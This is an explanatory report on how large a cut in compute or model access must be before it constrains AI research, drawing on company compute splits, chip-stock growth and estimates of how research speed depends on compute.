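# How much capacity must be removed before compute or access controls constrain AI development

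## What does it mean for a limit on AI capacity to bind?

Companies build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on large stocks of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. The computing power of these chips is called "compute". People who want to slow or steer AI tend to start with compute because it is physical and expensive, and few firms can make the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, and in the second half of that year several research groups drafted rules to limit the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. They call this "pacing", a term that *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses to mean running research on the most advanced systems below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

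A limit on AI capacity *binds* when it forces a developer to do less of the restricted activity than it otherwise would. Whether it binds depends on how much slack the developer has. A company that loses a tenth of its chips may continue its research at the same pace by giving up idle machines or serving fewer customers. In that case the limit does not bind the research, though it may still inconvenience the company and cost it money.

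### What a government or company can take away

The most obvious target is the compute that developers already use for training and inference. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model; inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. But a popular model answers many requests, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that inference for a widely used system can add up to several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did.

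The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand of them at half that speed perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and 5,000 of them perform the same number in 200 days. Legal definitions partly determine what counts towards the total. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on a very large dataset, but the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

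Developers own many types of chip, so a chip count means little until it is converted to a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job in GPU-hours and total them in a unit of this kind.

A limit can also remove access to capacity that a developer doesn't own. A developer short of chips can rent them from a cloud company, at home or abroad. One with a weaker model can query a rival's stronger model and train on the answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats both as ways Chinese companies draw on American capacity without owning it. Withdrawing access works only while the owner still controls the chips or the model. Once a company has published a model's parameters (an "open-weight"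 model), anyone with the hardware can run it. Barnett puts the files of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Governments can also restrict the production of new chips. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for the most advanced lithography machines and for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs. Barnett judges new production much easier to track than chips already sold. A production limit reduces the capacity that developers would have had later but leaves every installed chip running.

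### The binding condition

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Its capabilities research, meaning all the experiments, data generation, training and internal model use that make AI more capable, needs 60. Serving customers takes 30, and 10 are idle. The idle 10 are *spare capacity*, which the developer can lose without reducing anything it currently does. Larsen and Dean include in spare capacity machines kept ready in case others fail, downtime, and new racks that are not yet running. The 30 units that serve customers are *movable capacity*, meaning capacity used for something else that the developer could move to research.

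The developer can also use *substitution*, replacing lost compute with something other than its remaining chips. It might rent machines, hire more researchers or find a more efficient algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a shortage of training compute. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. It can also distil, reuse or fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original pre-training. Suppose all these measures together could replace 10 units.

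Now a government removes some amount of compute and leaves the developer to decide what to give up. If the developer values research above everything else, it protects research to the last. After a cut of size C it has 100 − C units left, plus 10 through substitution, and research shrinks only when that sum falls below 60. The cut must exceed 50. Written generally, with K for total capacity, N for what the restricted activity needs and S for what the developer can replace, the condition is

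C > K − N + S

K − N is all the capacity outside the restricted activity, both spare and movable, which here is 40 units. S adds another 10, so the first 50 units removed take nothing from research. Each further unit removed takes one unit from research, so a cut of 70 leaves it with 40 of its original 60 units.

The same calculation covers a halt in chip production if K and N stand for the capacity the developer would later have had and needed. Suppose it planned to grow its total capacity from 100 units to 200, and the share used for research from 60 to 120. With no new chips it stays at 100, which is a cut of 100 from the plan. The margin is 200 − 120 + 10 = 90, so the halt only just binds, and research reaches 110 units instead of 120 if the developer gives up all other uses. The halt has no effect on research in the early months, before the planned need outgrows the installed stock.

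### Who decides what to give up

The figure of 50 depends on the developer ranking research first. Some companies would rank it lower because they have customers, contracts and investors. The table applies the same cuts to the same developer and varies only the order in which it makes sacrifices. In every case, the developer gives up idle machines first and uses all its means of substitution for research.

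| Size of general cut | Research protected first | Research and customers share the loss in proportion | Customers protected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 43 | 30 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Cut at which research starts to fall | 50 | 25 | 20 |

*Units of compute, or their equivalent, that research still has after the cut; it had 60 before.*

If a government removes half of a company's chips, the company's research may fall by half or not at all, and the number of chips removed isn't enough to tell which. A *general cut* like this lets the company choose what to give up, and the company has the strongest reason to protect its research.

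A *targeted cut* limits only the compute that goes to research and leaves the total unchanged. If the rule allows 50 units for research, the developer replaces the missing 10 and research loses nothing. If it allows 45, research loses 5. The developer can't move its other 40 units to research, so the margin is only S, or 10 units, compared with 50 under a general cut.

Most of the pacing proposals of 2026 have this form. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to serve outside customers. A 70% minimum would leave the developer above at most 30 units for research, or 40 with substitution. If the developer protected its research from a general cut, a government would have to remove 70 of the 100 units to get the same result. Under the minimum share, the developer keeps all its chips and earns more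 from them than before.

Another targeted limit restricts which models may help with research, but not the chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag of N months as a rule under which a company doing AI research may use only models at least N months old, or models no more capable than those it had trained N months earlier. To slow AI development, the rule has to cover the company's own research use. ChinaTalk observes that delaying only a model's public release does not slow the growth of capabilities, since the company keeps building in the meantime.

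A targeted limit has a small margin to overcome only if S is small, and S depends on how the rule is worded. AI Futures Project describes several ways around its own proposal. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the limit takes effect and use them afterwards. It could also disguise capabilities research as customer service by selling inference to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and pass the data back. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what their customers send. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds limits on inputs such as compute attractive because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are fairly easy to game. In the terms used here, he suspects that S is larger than it looks. A general cut is less vulnerable to relabelling because it reduces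 the chips available for all kinds of work.

### Need is not a fixed number

The condition treats N as a strict requirement, so if N is 60 units, the research falls short with 59. Some projects are somewhat like this, such as a training run of a given size, which needs a fixed number of FLOP. Research as a whole has no such threshold, because a laboratory with less compute drops its least promising experiments first and does the rest more slowly. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that loses a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect.

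Parrack estimates that, at equal capability, a leading American laboratory does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with about 3.5 times less compute. By that ratio, a laboratory that lost some 70% of its compute would lose a little under half its speed. The estimate compares two competitors, and nobody has tested it by cutting a laboratory's compute by 70%. If it is even roughly right, though, a limit can bind, in the strict sense that the developer has less compute for research than it wants, and still slow progress much less than the size of the cut suggests.

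N also changes over time. It rises each year for a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but falls for one that wants only to reach a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year. A project that needs 60 units today would need 20 after a year at the slow end of that range and one unit at the fast end. At the slow end, a general cut would have to exceed 90 units to stop our developer's project. At the fast end, no cut would be enough, because the developer could replace more compute than the project needs. The range is wide enough to support very different policies, but at either end a limit fixed in absolute terms loosens over the years. A limit fixed as a share loosens as the developer's total grows. If its stock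 doubles to 200 units, 30% of it is 60, which is all that its research used in the beginning.

No single number fits all research, either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many of a catalogue of past algorithmic improvements a developer could have made under a given compute cap. Even a cap of eight H100s, a very small amount of hardware, would have ruled out only about half. The cap binds only on innovations that needed large experiments. A limit on capabilities research also requires a definition of it. Larsen and Dean include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, including safety research that does so, and admit that they have no crisp definition. A narrower definition would reduce N on paper, but some of the activity would continue under another heading.

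### Cost, delay and prevention

People who argue about whether limits on AI "work" often have different effects in mind. The mildest is a higher cost, which alone does not change what a rich and determined developer can do this year. If a developer protects its research, a general cut of 30 units does not bind on that research, but the developer loses its idle machines, has to pay for 10 units' worth of substitutes and must still turn away a third of its customers' requests. In time, these losses may affect the research too, through lower revenue and a smaller budget for chips. A higher price for chips has much the same effect.

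Delay is a stronger effect, and the usual result of a binding limit. The training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP described above takes 100 days on 10,000 chips. If half the chips are removed and can't be replaced, the same run takes 200 days and produces the same model. Larsen and Dean present their own proposal as a delay. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, by one year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable regime in place.

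Prevention requires much more, because the capacity left to a developer must stay too small for the activity however long the developer persists. The limit therefore has to keep pace with new chips, better algorithms and every other form of substitution. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced systems. They distinguish a short pause from a long moratorium, and think that the understanding needed to end the moratorium safely could take decades to acquire. Barnett doubts that limits on chips would be enough for such a policy. He argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to restrain progress for more than a few months. He also wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After training, the relevant N is the few chips that run a copy rather than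 the tens of thousands that training took, and no government could be sure that every copy was gone.

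## How much of a developer's compute is spare or movable?

Larsen and Dean illustrate their pacing proposal with an "example compute disclosure", a full breakdown of one AI company's compute that uses illustrative rather than measured numbers. Capabilities research takes 64%, and another 2% goes to customer requests that the company later trains on, so 66% feeds capabilities. Other customer requests take 19%, classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, research with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle. Larsen and Dean write that they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

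Under the binding condition, and ignoring substitution, a company that splits 100 units this way and protects its capabilities research can lose 34 of them before that research shrinks. Of those 34, 7 are spare and 27 are movable, and most of the movable units serve customers. If the company also refused to cut its misuse classifiers and its other research, it could lose only 26, although the classifiers would have less to check with fewer customers.

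### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Real companies have disclosed less, and mostly in dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI computing, estimated the 2024 spending of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from press reports about documents shown to investors. By its estimate, OpenAI spent roughly $6.8 billion on rented compute, with $5 billion (74%) going to research and training and $1.8 billion (26%) to inference. These figures are uncertain because the documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and because Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The total probably also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

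Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion research budget, or a tenth, paid for the training runs that produced finished models, and that the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. A developer therefore needs research compute mostly for many smaller jobs.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. By Epoch AI's count, spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but spending on inference grew faster.

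Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved in the opposite direction. Its prospectus for a public share sale gives a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down this bill, partly using estimates by Tom's Hardware, which published the article. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% and free access to Claude for at most 7%. Training, research and internal use made up at least 66%, up from about 51% in the first half of 2025.

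| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Customers | Idle | Largest general cut that spares research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's example | 66% capabilities, 4% other | 19%, plus 4% for misuse classifiers | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% | no figure | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | no figure | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% | no figure | up to 49% |
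| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% | no figure | up to 34% |

*The OpenAI figure for 2024 and both Anthropic figures are shares of spending. The last column assumes that the company protects research first and replaces nothing. In the example it protects only capabilities research.*

The match between the two 66% figures is partly a coincidence. Anthropic's figure covers everything except serving customers, so it includes safety research and any idle machines. Its need for *capabilities* compute may be some way below 66%, which would make its margin wider than a third. Even so, the real companies' margins fall between a quarter and a half, and the invented example's margin is well inside that range.

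Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 0.84 to 1.72 million. A third of the median is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet a year earlier.

The chips also seem to be movable between workloads in practice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and describes them as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company doesn't disclose how it allocates them.

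### How much is idle?

None of the companies' own figures above includes an idle share, so the 7% in the example cannot be checked directly. Indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that leading developers had little to spare. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes frequent outages at Anthropic that spring, and at least three occasions on which a botched attempt to free up capacity made its coding product worse. One of these went uncorrected for over a month. Anthropic would probably not have taken such risks with its main source of revenue if it had had plenty of idle machines.

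Companies also ordered far ahead. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the prospectus. These commitments are weaker evidence of a shortage than the outages are, because they reflect what the company expects to need in 2027 and later.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. That means between a fifth and two fifths of all AI chips sold were not yet in service. A developer can't give these up to absorb a cut today, but they will come into service over the following months, so they count as growth rather than spare capacity. The installation lag may be shrinking. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out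 AI chips, reported that it took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue. By the end of that year, it reported first revenue "within weeks" of delivery.

The clearest case of poorly used chips is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Second Thoughts judged that its owner, Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), couldn't make use of it. In the spring of 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, which also took part of a second site, at up to $15 billion a year. One developer had a whole data centre to spare, but compute was scarce enough that a rival quickly took it over. A government that counts on one company's spare capacity may therefore find that another company has already rented it.

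The idle share in Larsen and Dean's example doesn't include chips that are busy but run at a fraction of their peak speed because of poor software. Engineers could recover some of that lost speed, but doing so takes work and counts as substitution, not spare capacity.

Taken together, this evidence makes 7% a plausible figure for a leading developer in 2026, though it may be too high. The figure could rise in 2027 if some of the machines on order stand idle. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it is meant to support. For now, nearly all of the margin is compute that serves customers.

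### Customers pay for the chips

A company that turns customers away to free up compute loses income it uses to rent its chips. This mattered less in 2025, when Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Investors therefore covered much of the bill. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion and compute cost $8.95 billion, of which only $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers. Revenue was nearly seven times the cost of serving those customers, and it paid for the research as well.

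Anthropic would still owe most of its planned infrastructure spending if it lost its customers. Reuters found that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The total has since grown, and the filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Revenue was $17 billion in the latest quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so the amount due that year is about equal to a year's revenue at that pace ($68 billion).

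Anthropic could still hold out for a while. It expected to receive about $84.6 billion from its share sale and an accompanying private placement, which would cover the payments due in that year with some left over. From early 2027, it can also end its agreement with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 90 days' notice, as can SpaceXAI. That agreement will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, so this one accounts for more than a third of the total. If a government removed the chips covered by that agreement, Anthropic could stop paying for them. Under most of the other contracts, it would owe the minimum payment whether or not it could use the machines.

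A company could also move compute away from customers gradually. Free users take up to 7% of Anthropic's compute and would presumably go first because they pay nothing, followed by the customers who bring in the least revenue per chip. With demand above supply, the company could also charge the remaining customers more. The first units of compute moved away from customers therefore cost much less revenue than the average suggests, while the last units cost far more than a company could bear for long.

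Companies' behavior during the shortage is some evidence of how they rank research against serving customers. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Yet in the first half of 2026 it put at least 66% of its compute spending into training, research and internal use, a larger share than the year before. When demand exceeds its capacity, it buys compute at short notice, at a higher price per unit. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the company's return to an operating loss in the third quarter to $5 billion of such purchases. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers, but it chose, at least in part, to rent extra ones at a loss.

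This evidence comes from one company over nine months, when no law restricted it and investors were eager to support it. Some of those investors might rank the uses of compute differently. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, argues that a lack of compute, not of model intelligence, holds the market back, and that a 20–30% slower pace of improvement wouldn't change the economics, Inc. Russia reports. Murphy's fund holds a stake in Anthropic worth about $14 billion, so he has reason to play down the harm from a slowdown. But if shareholders came to agree with him, a company facing a general cut in compute would reduce research early, and the cut would constrain AI development long before a third of the chips were gone. Against this, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on its ability to keep developing the most capable models, according to Financial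 Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The evidence suggests that about a third of a developer's compute is spare or movable in a cut that lasts some months. The share is probably a good deal smaller in a cut that lasts years, because a company can't finance its research without revenue from the customers it gave up.

### New chips as a third margin

The stock of chips also grows during a cut that lasts years. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson summarises a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022. Capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A newer estimate on the front page of Epoch AI's website shows slower growth, with quarterly *additions* growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The total stock still tripled during 2025, a doubling time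 of about seven and a half months. If additions keep growing at only 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate.

Suppose a government removes a share r of a stock that doubles every d months, and that what remains goes on growing at the same rate. After t months the stock is (1 − r) × 2^(t/d) times its original size. Setting this equal to 1 gives the time until the loss is made good:

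t = d × log₂(1/(1 − r))

If the compute stock doubles every seven months (d = 7), it takes seven months to recover from a 50% cut and about 23 months from a 90% cut. Each further halving of the remaining stock adds another seven months.

The formula assumes that a company with half the chips also adds new ones half as fast. That is reasonable if the company buys new chips with revenue from the old ones, or if the government also halves deliveries. But removing chips from a data centre doesn't slow chip production, and Anthropic's suppliers have contracts to deliver for years ahead. If deliveries continue as planned, the new chips only have to make up the missing share r, and the time falls to d × log₂(1 + r).

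| Share removed | New chips in proportion to what is left, d = 7 | The same, d = 9 | Deliveries continue as planned, d = 7 | The same, d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 14.0 | 18.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 23.3 | 29.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

*Months until the stock is back at its size before the cut.*

The difference is largest for deep cuts. Removing 90% of the installed chips causes a delay of almost two years under one assumption and about six and a half months under the other, so the effect of a large one-off cut depends mainly on later deliveries.

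If a company protects capabilities research first, the compute for that research recovers sooner than the total stock does. In the split from Larsen and Dean's example, research uses 66 of the company's 100 units. A cut of half leaves 50 units. Even on the slower assumption, with d = 7, the stock is back at 66 units in under three months, which is enough to run research at its previous level.

A company that regrows its compute to the old level is still behind, because it had planned to have more by then. If it loses half its compute and then grows in proportion to what is left, it stays seven months behind its plan permanently. If deliveries instead continue as planned, the shortfall stays at half of the original stock while the total grows about elevenfold in two years, so by then the shortfall is less than 5% of the total.

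Leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing faster still. They can grow this fast because the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty for them to rent. But in Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute, and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

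Production may slow too. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after that year. If the stock doubled every two years instead of every seven months, a halved stock would take two years to recover by the proportional formula. At the rates of 2025 and 2026, to hold a company at half of its planned compute, a government has to withhold half of the original stock on the first day, an amount equal to the full original stock after seven months, and twice the original stock after fourteen months.

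## How much does AI research slow when its compute is cut?

Once a cut has used up a company's spare and movable compute, every further chip removed comes out of research. Research then usually slows by a smaller percentage than its compute falls, because researchers can partly make up for missing experiments by planning the remaining ones better. Economists describe this relationship with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

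### A formula with labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a simple formula with two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes it this way: the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. Labour supplies the ideas and the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests.

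If labour stays the same and research compute falls by half, the pace of research falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of what it was. After a 90% cut, it falls to about 35% of the original pace. To halve the pace, a government would have to remove about 79% of the research compute.

A general cut has to be even larger if the company protects its research. In Larsen and Dean's example, losing half of all chips would reduce the compute for capabilities research only from 66 units to 50, so the research would run at 88% of its old pace. Halving the pace would take a general cut of about 86%.

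The exponents are Greenblatt's estimates, and other evidence can check them only roughly. In a formula of this kind, a company that wants the most progress for its money spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, which here means 55% on researchers and 45% on compute. But Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than research compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. That suggests a compute exponent above 0.5. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute goes with 1.9 times the speed implies an exponent of 0.51. If the exponent were 0.6, halving compute would leave 66% of the pace, and a 90% cut would leave 25%. Greenblatt's numbers may therefore understate how much a cut slows research, mainly when the cut is deep.

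The formula also leaves out the AI progress that comes from larger training runs, which a compute limit can restrict directly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast if AI help were worth as much to Anthropic as having its employees work at four times their speed, a scenario Greenblatt thinks very unlikely. In the formula, quadrupling labour makes software progress 2.1 times as fast. The two figures are consistent if software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. In that case, a limit that halved research compute and also stopped training runs from growing would roughly halve the overall pace.

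Holding labour constant is also less realistic than it used to be, because AI systems now do part of the work and run on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count labour as human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the company's inference compute can run. If AI supplies half of this labour, and the company cuts its AI researchers and its experiments in the same proportion, halving compute leaves 62% of the pace, compared with 73% when labour is held constant. A 90% cut leaves 26% instead of 35%. If AI did all the research, the pace would fall in proportion to compute.

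### Substitutes and complements

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, usually written σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily the two can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A company that can easily run more experiments instead of hiring has a high σ. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more, σ is zero, and the two inputs are strict complements.

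For other values, economists use a more general formula that keeps σ constant. Let c be the fraction of compute that remains. If labour doesn't change, and compute initially has the same 45% weight as in Greenblatt's formula, the remaining pace is

(0.45 × c^ρ + 0.55)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace after compute is halved | Pace after a 90% cut | Cut that halves the pace |
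|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 69% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 73% | 35% | 79% |
| 2.58 | 76% | 51% | 91% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 78% | 60% | none |

*Percentages of the original pace, with labour unchanged. With perfect substitutes, research without any compute would still run at 55%.*

If compute is cut by half, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is close to zero, but if compute is cut by 90%, it makes a sixfold difference. Anyone proposing a deep limit therefore needs an estimate of the elasticity, which matters much less for a moderate limit.

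The table also assumes that the laboratory starts with labour and compute in balance. If it has more compute than its researchers can use, the first part of a cut costs almost nothing, even when the two are complements. This could happen when AI can do some research tasks but not others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling for that case. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ, here between tasks, is below 1, then research capacity can't exceed

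human labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however much compute the AI systems have. With α and σ both at 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the humans could do alone. A laboratory whose AI labour is a hundred times its human labour is already within 1% of that ceiling, and losing half of the AI labour would cost it only another 1%. If AI and human labour were equal, the same loss would cost a quarter of its capacity. This ceiling covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Experiments need compute of their own.

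### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated each company's headcount, wages, compute prices and research compute for the years between 2014 and 2024 for which they had data, which gave them 27 observations. Wages had risen a great deal relative to the price of compute. They used a regression to estimate how much the companies had responded by using more compute per employee.

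The first version of the model measures compute in operations and gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy substitutes. The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. As the largest models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and compute look like strict complements.

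According to the table above, a 90% cut would slow research to about half its previous pace under the first estimate and a tenth under the second. The second estimate also depends on what the company does with its training runs. If it halves research compute and training compute together, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because the frontier model is half the size. Research on algorithms continues at the same pace, though the company ends up with smaller models. If a rule limits only experiments while the training runs stay as large as before, the pace falls in proportion to the cut.

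Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption in the version that depends on it most, and they warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, when final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research budget by Epoch AI's count. An error that stayed the same over the years would drop out of the regression, but one that changed would distort the result.

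In their robustness checks, the second estimate stays near or below zero. The first is less stable, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. The 0.89 estimate is close to the 1 that Greenblatt assumes, so his formula is a reasonable but unconfirmed middle case.

Other research gives some support to each version. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger training scales. Small experiments would understate the value of such changes, which favours the second version. The first version gets support from the estimate that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of past algorithmic improvements. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts "disagree wildly" on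 whether software progress can feed on itself, and dependence on compute is one reason they give for doubting it. Whitfill and Wu also want randomised trials of the elasticity, which a company could run by giving some of its research teams less compute for a few months.

### When AI improves AI

The elasticity matters more once AI does much of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, the algorithms already found make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which do better research. Each loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithms become 1% better.

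Whitfill and Wu derive the condition under which progress becomes explosive with a fixed amount of compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, the elasticities of the two loops must add up to more than 1. The second loop's elasticity is 0.55 once AI can fully replace human researchers, so the first loop's must exceed 0.45. If σ is below 1, a lack of experiments eventually stops the second loop, and the first loop's elasticity would have to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible". If σ is above 1 and researchers can work in parallel without getting in each other's way, the first loop's elasticity only has to exceed zero.

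In the middle case, the condition for an explosion doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so a cut can't prevent an explosion that would otherwise happen, but it slows the whole process. Halving the compute for experiments makes every step take 1.37 times as long, so a year of progress takes a little over 16 months. After a 90% cut, it takes almost three years. The delay is longer if the company also has to cut the compute that runs its AI researchers.

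Cunningham and colleagues list several bottlenecks that could weaken the second loop. One is human labour, because AI can help with only some parts of research. The others are compute for experiments, for inference and for training. A government that limits compute tightens these three but not the labour bottleneck.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice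 as Fast* (2026). METR's main measurement uses an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

METR estimates that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and agreed that AI speeds up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much",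 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

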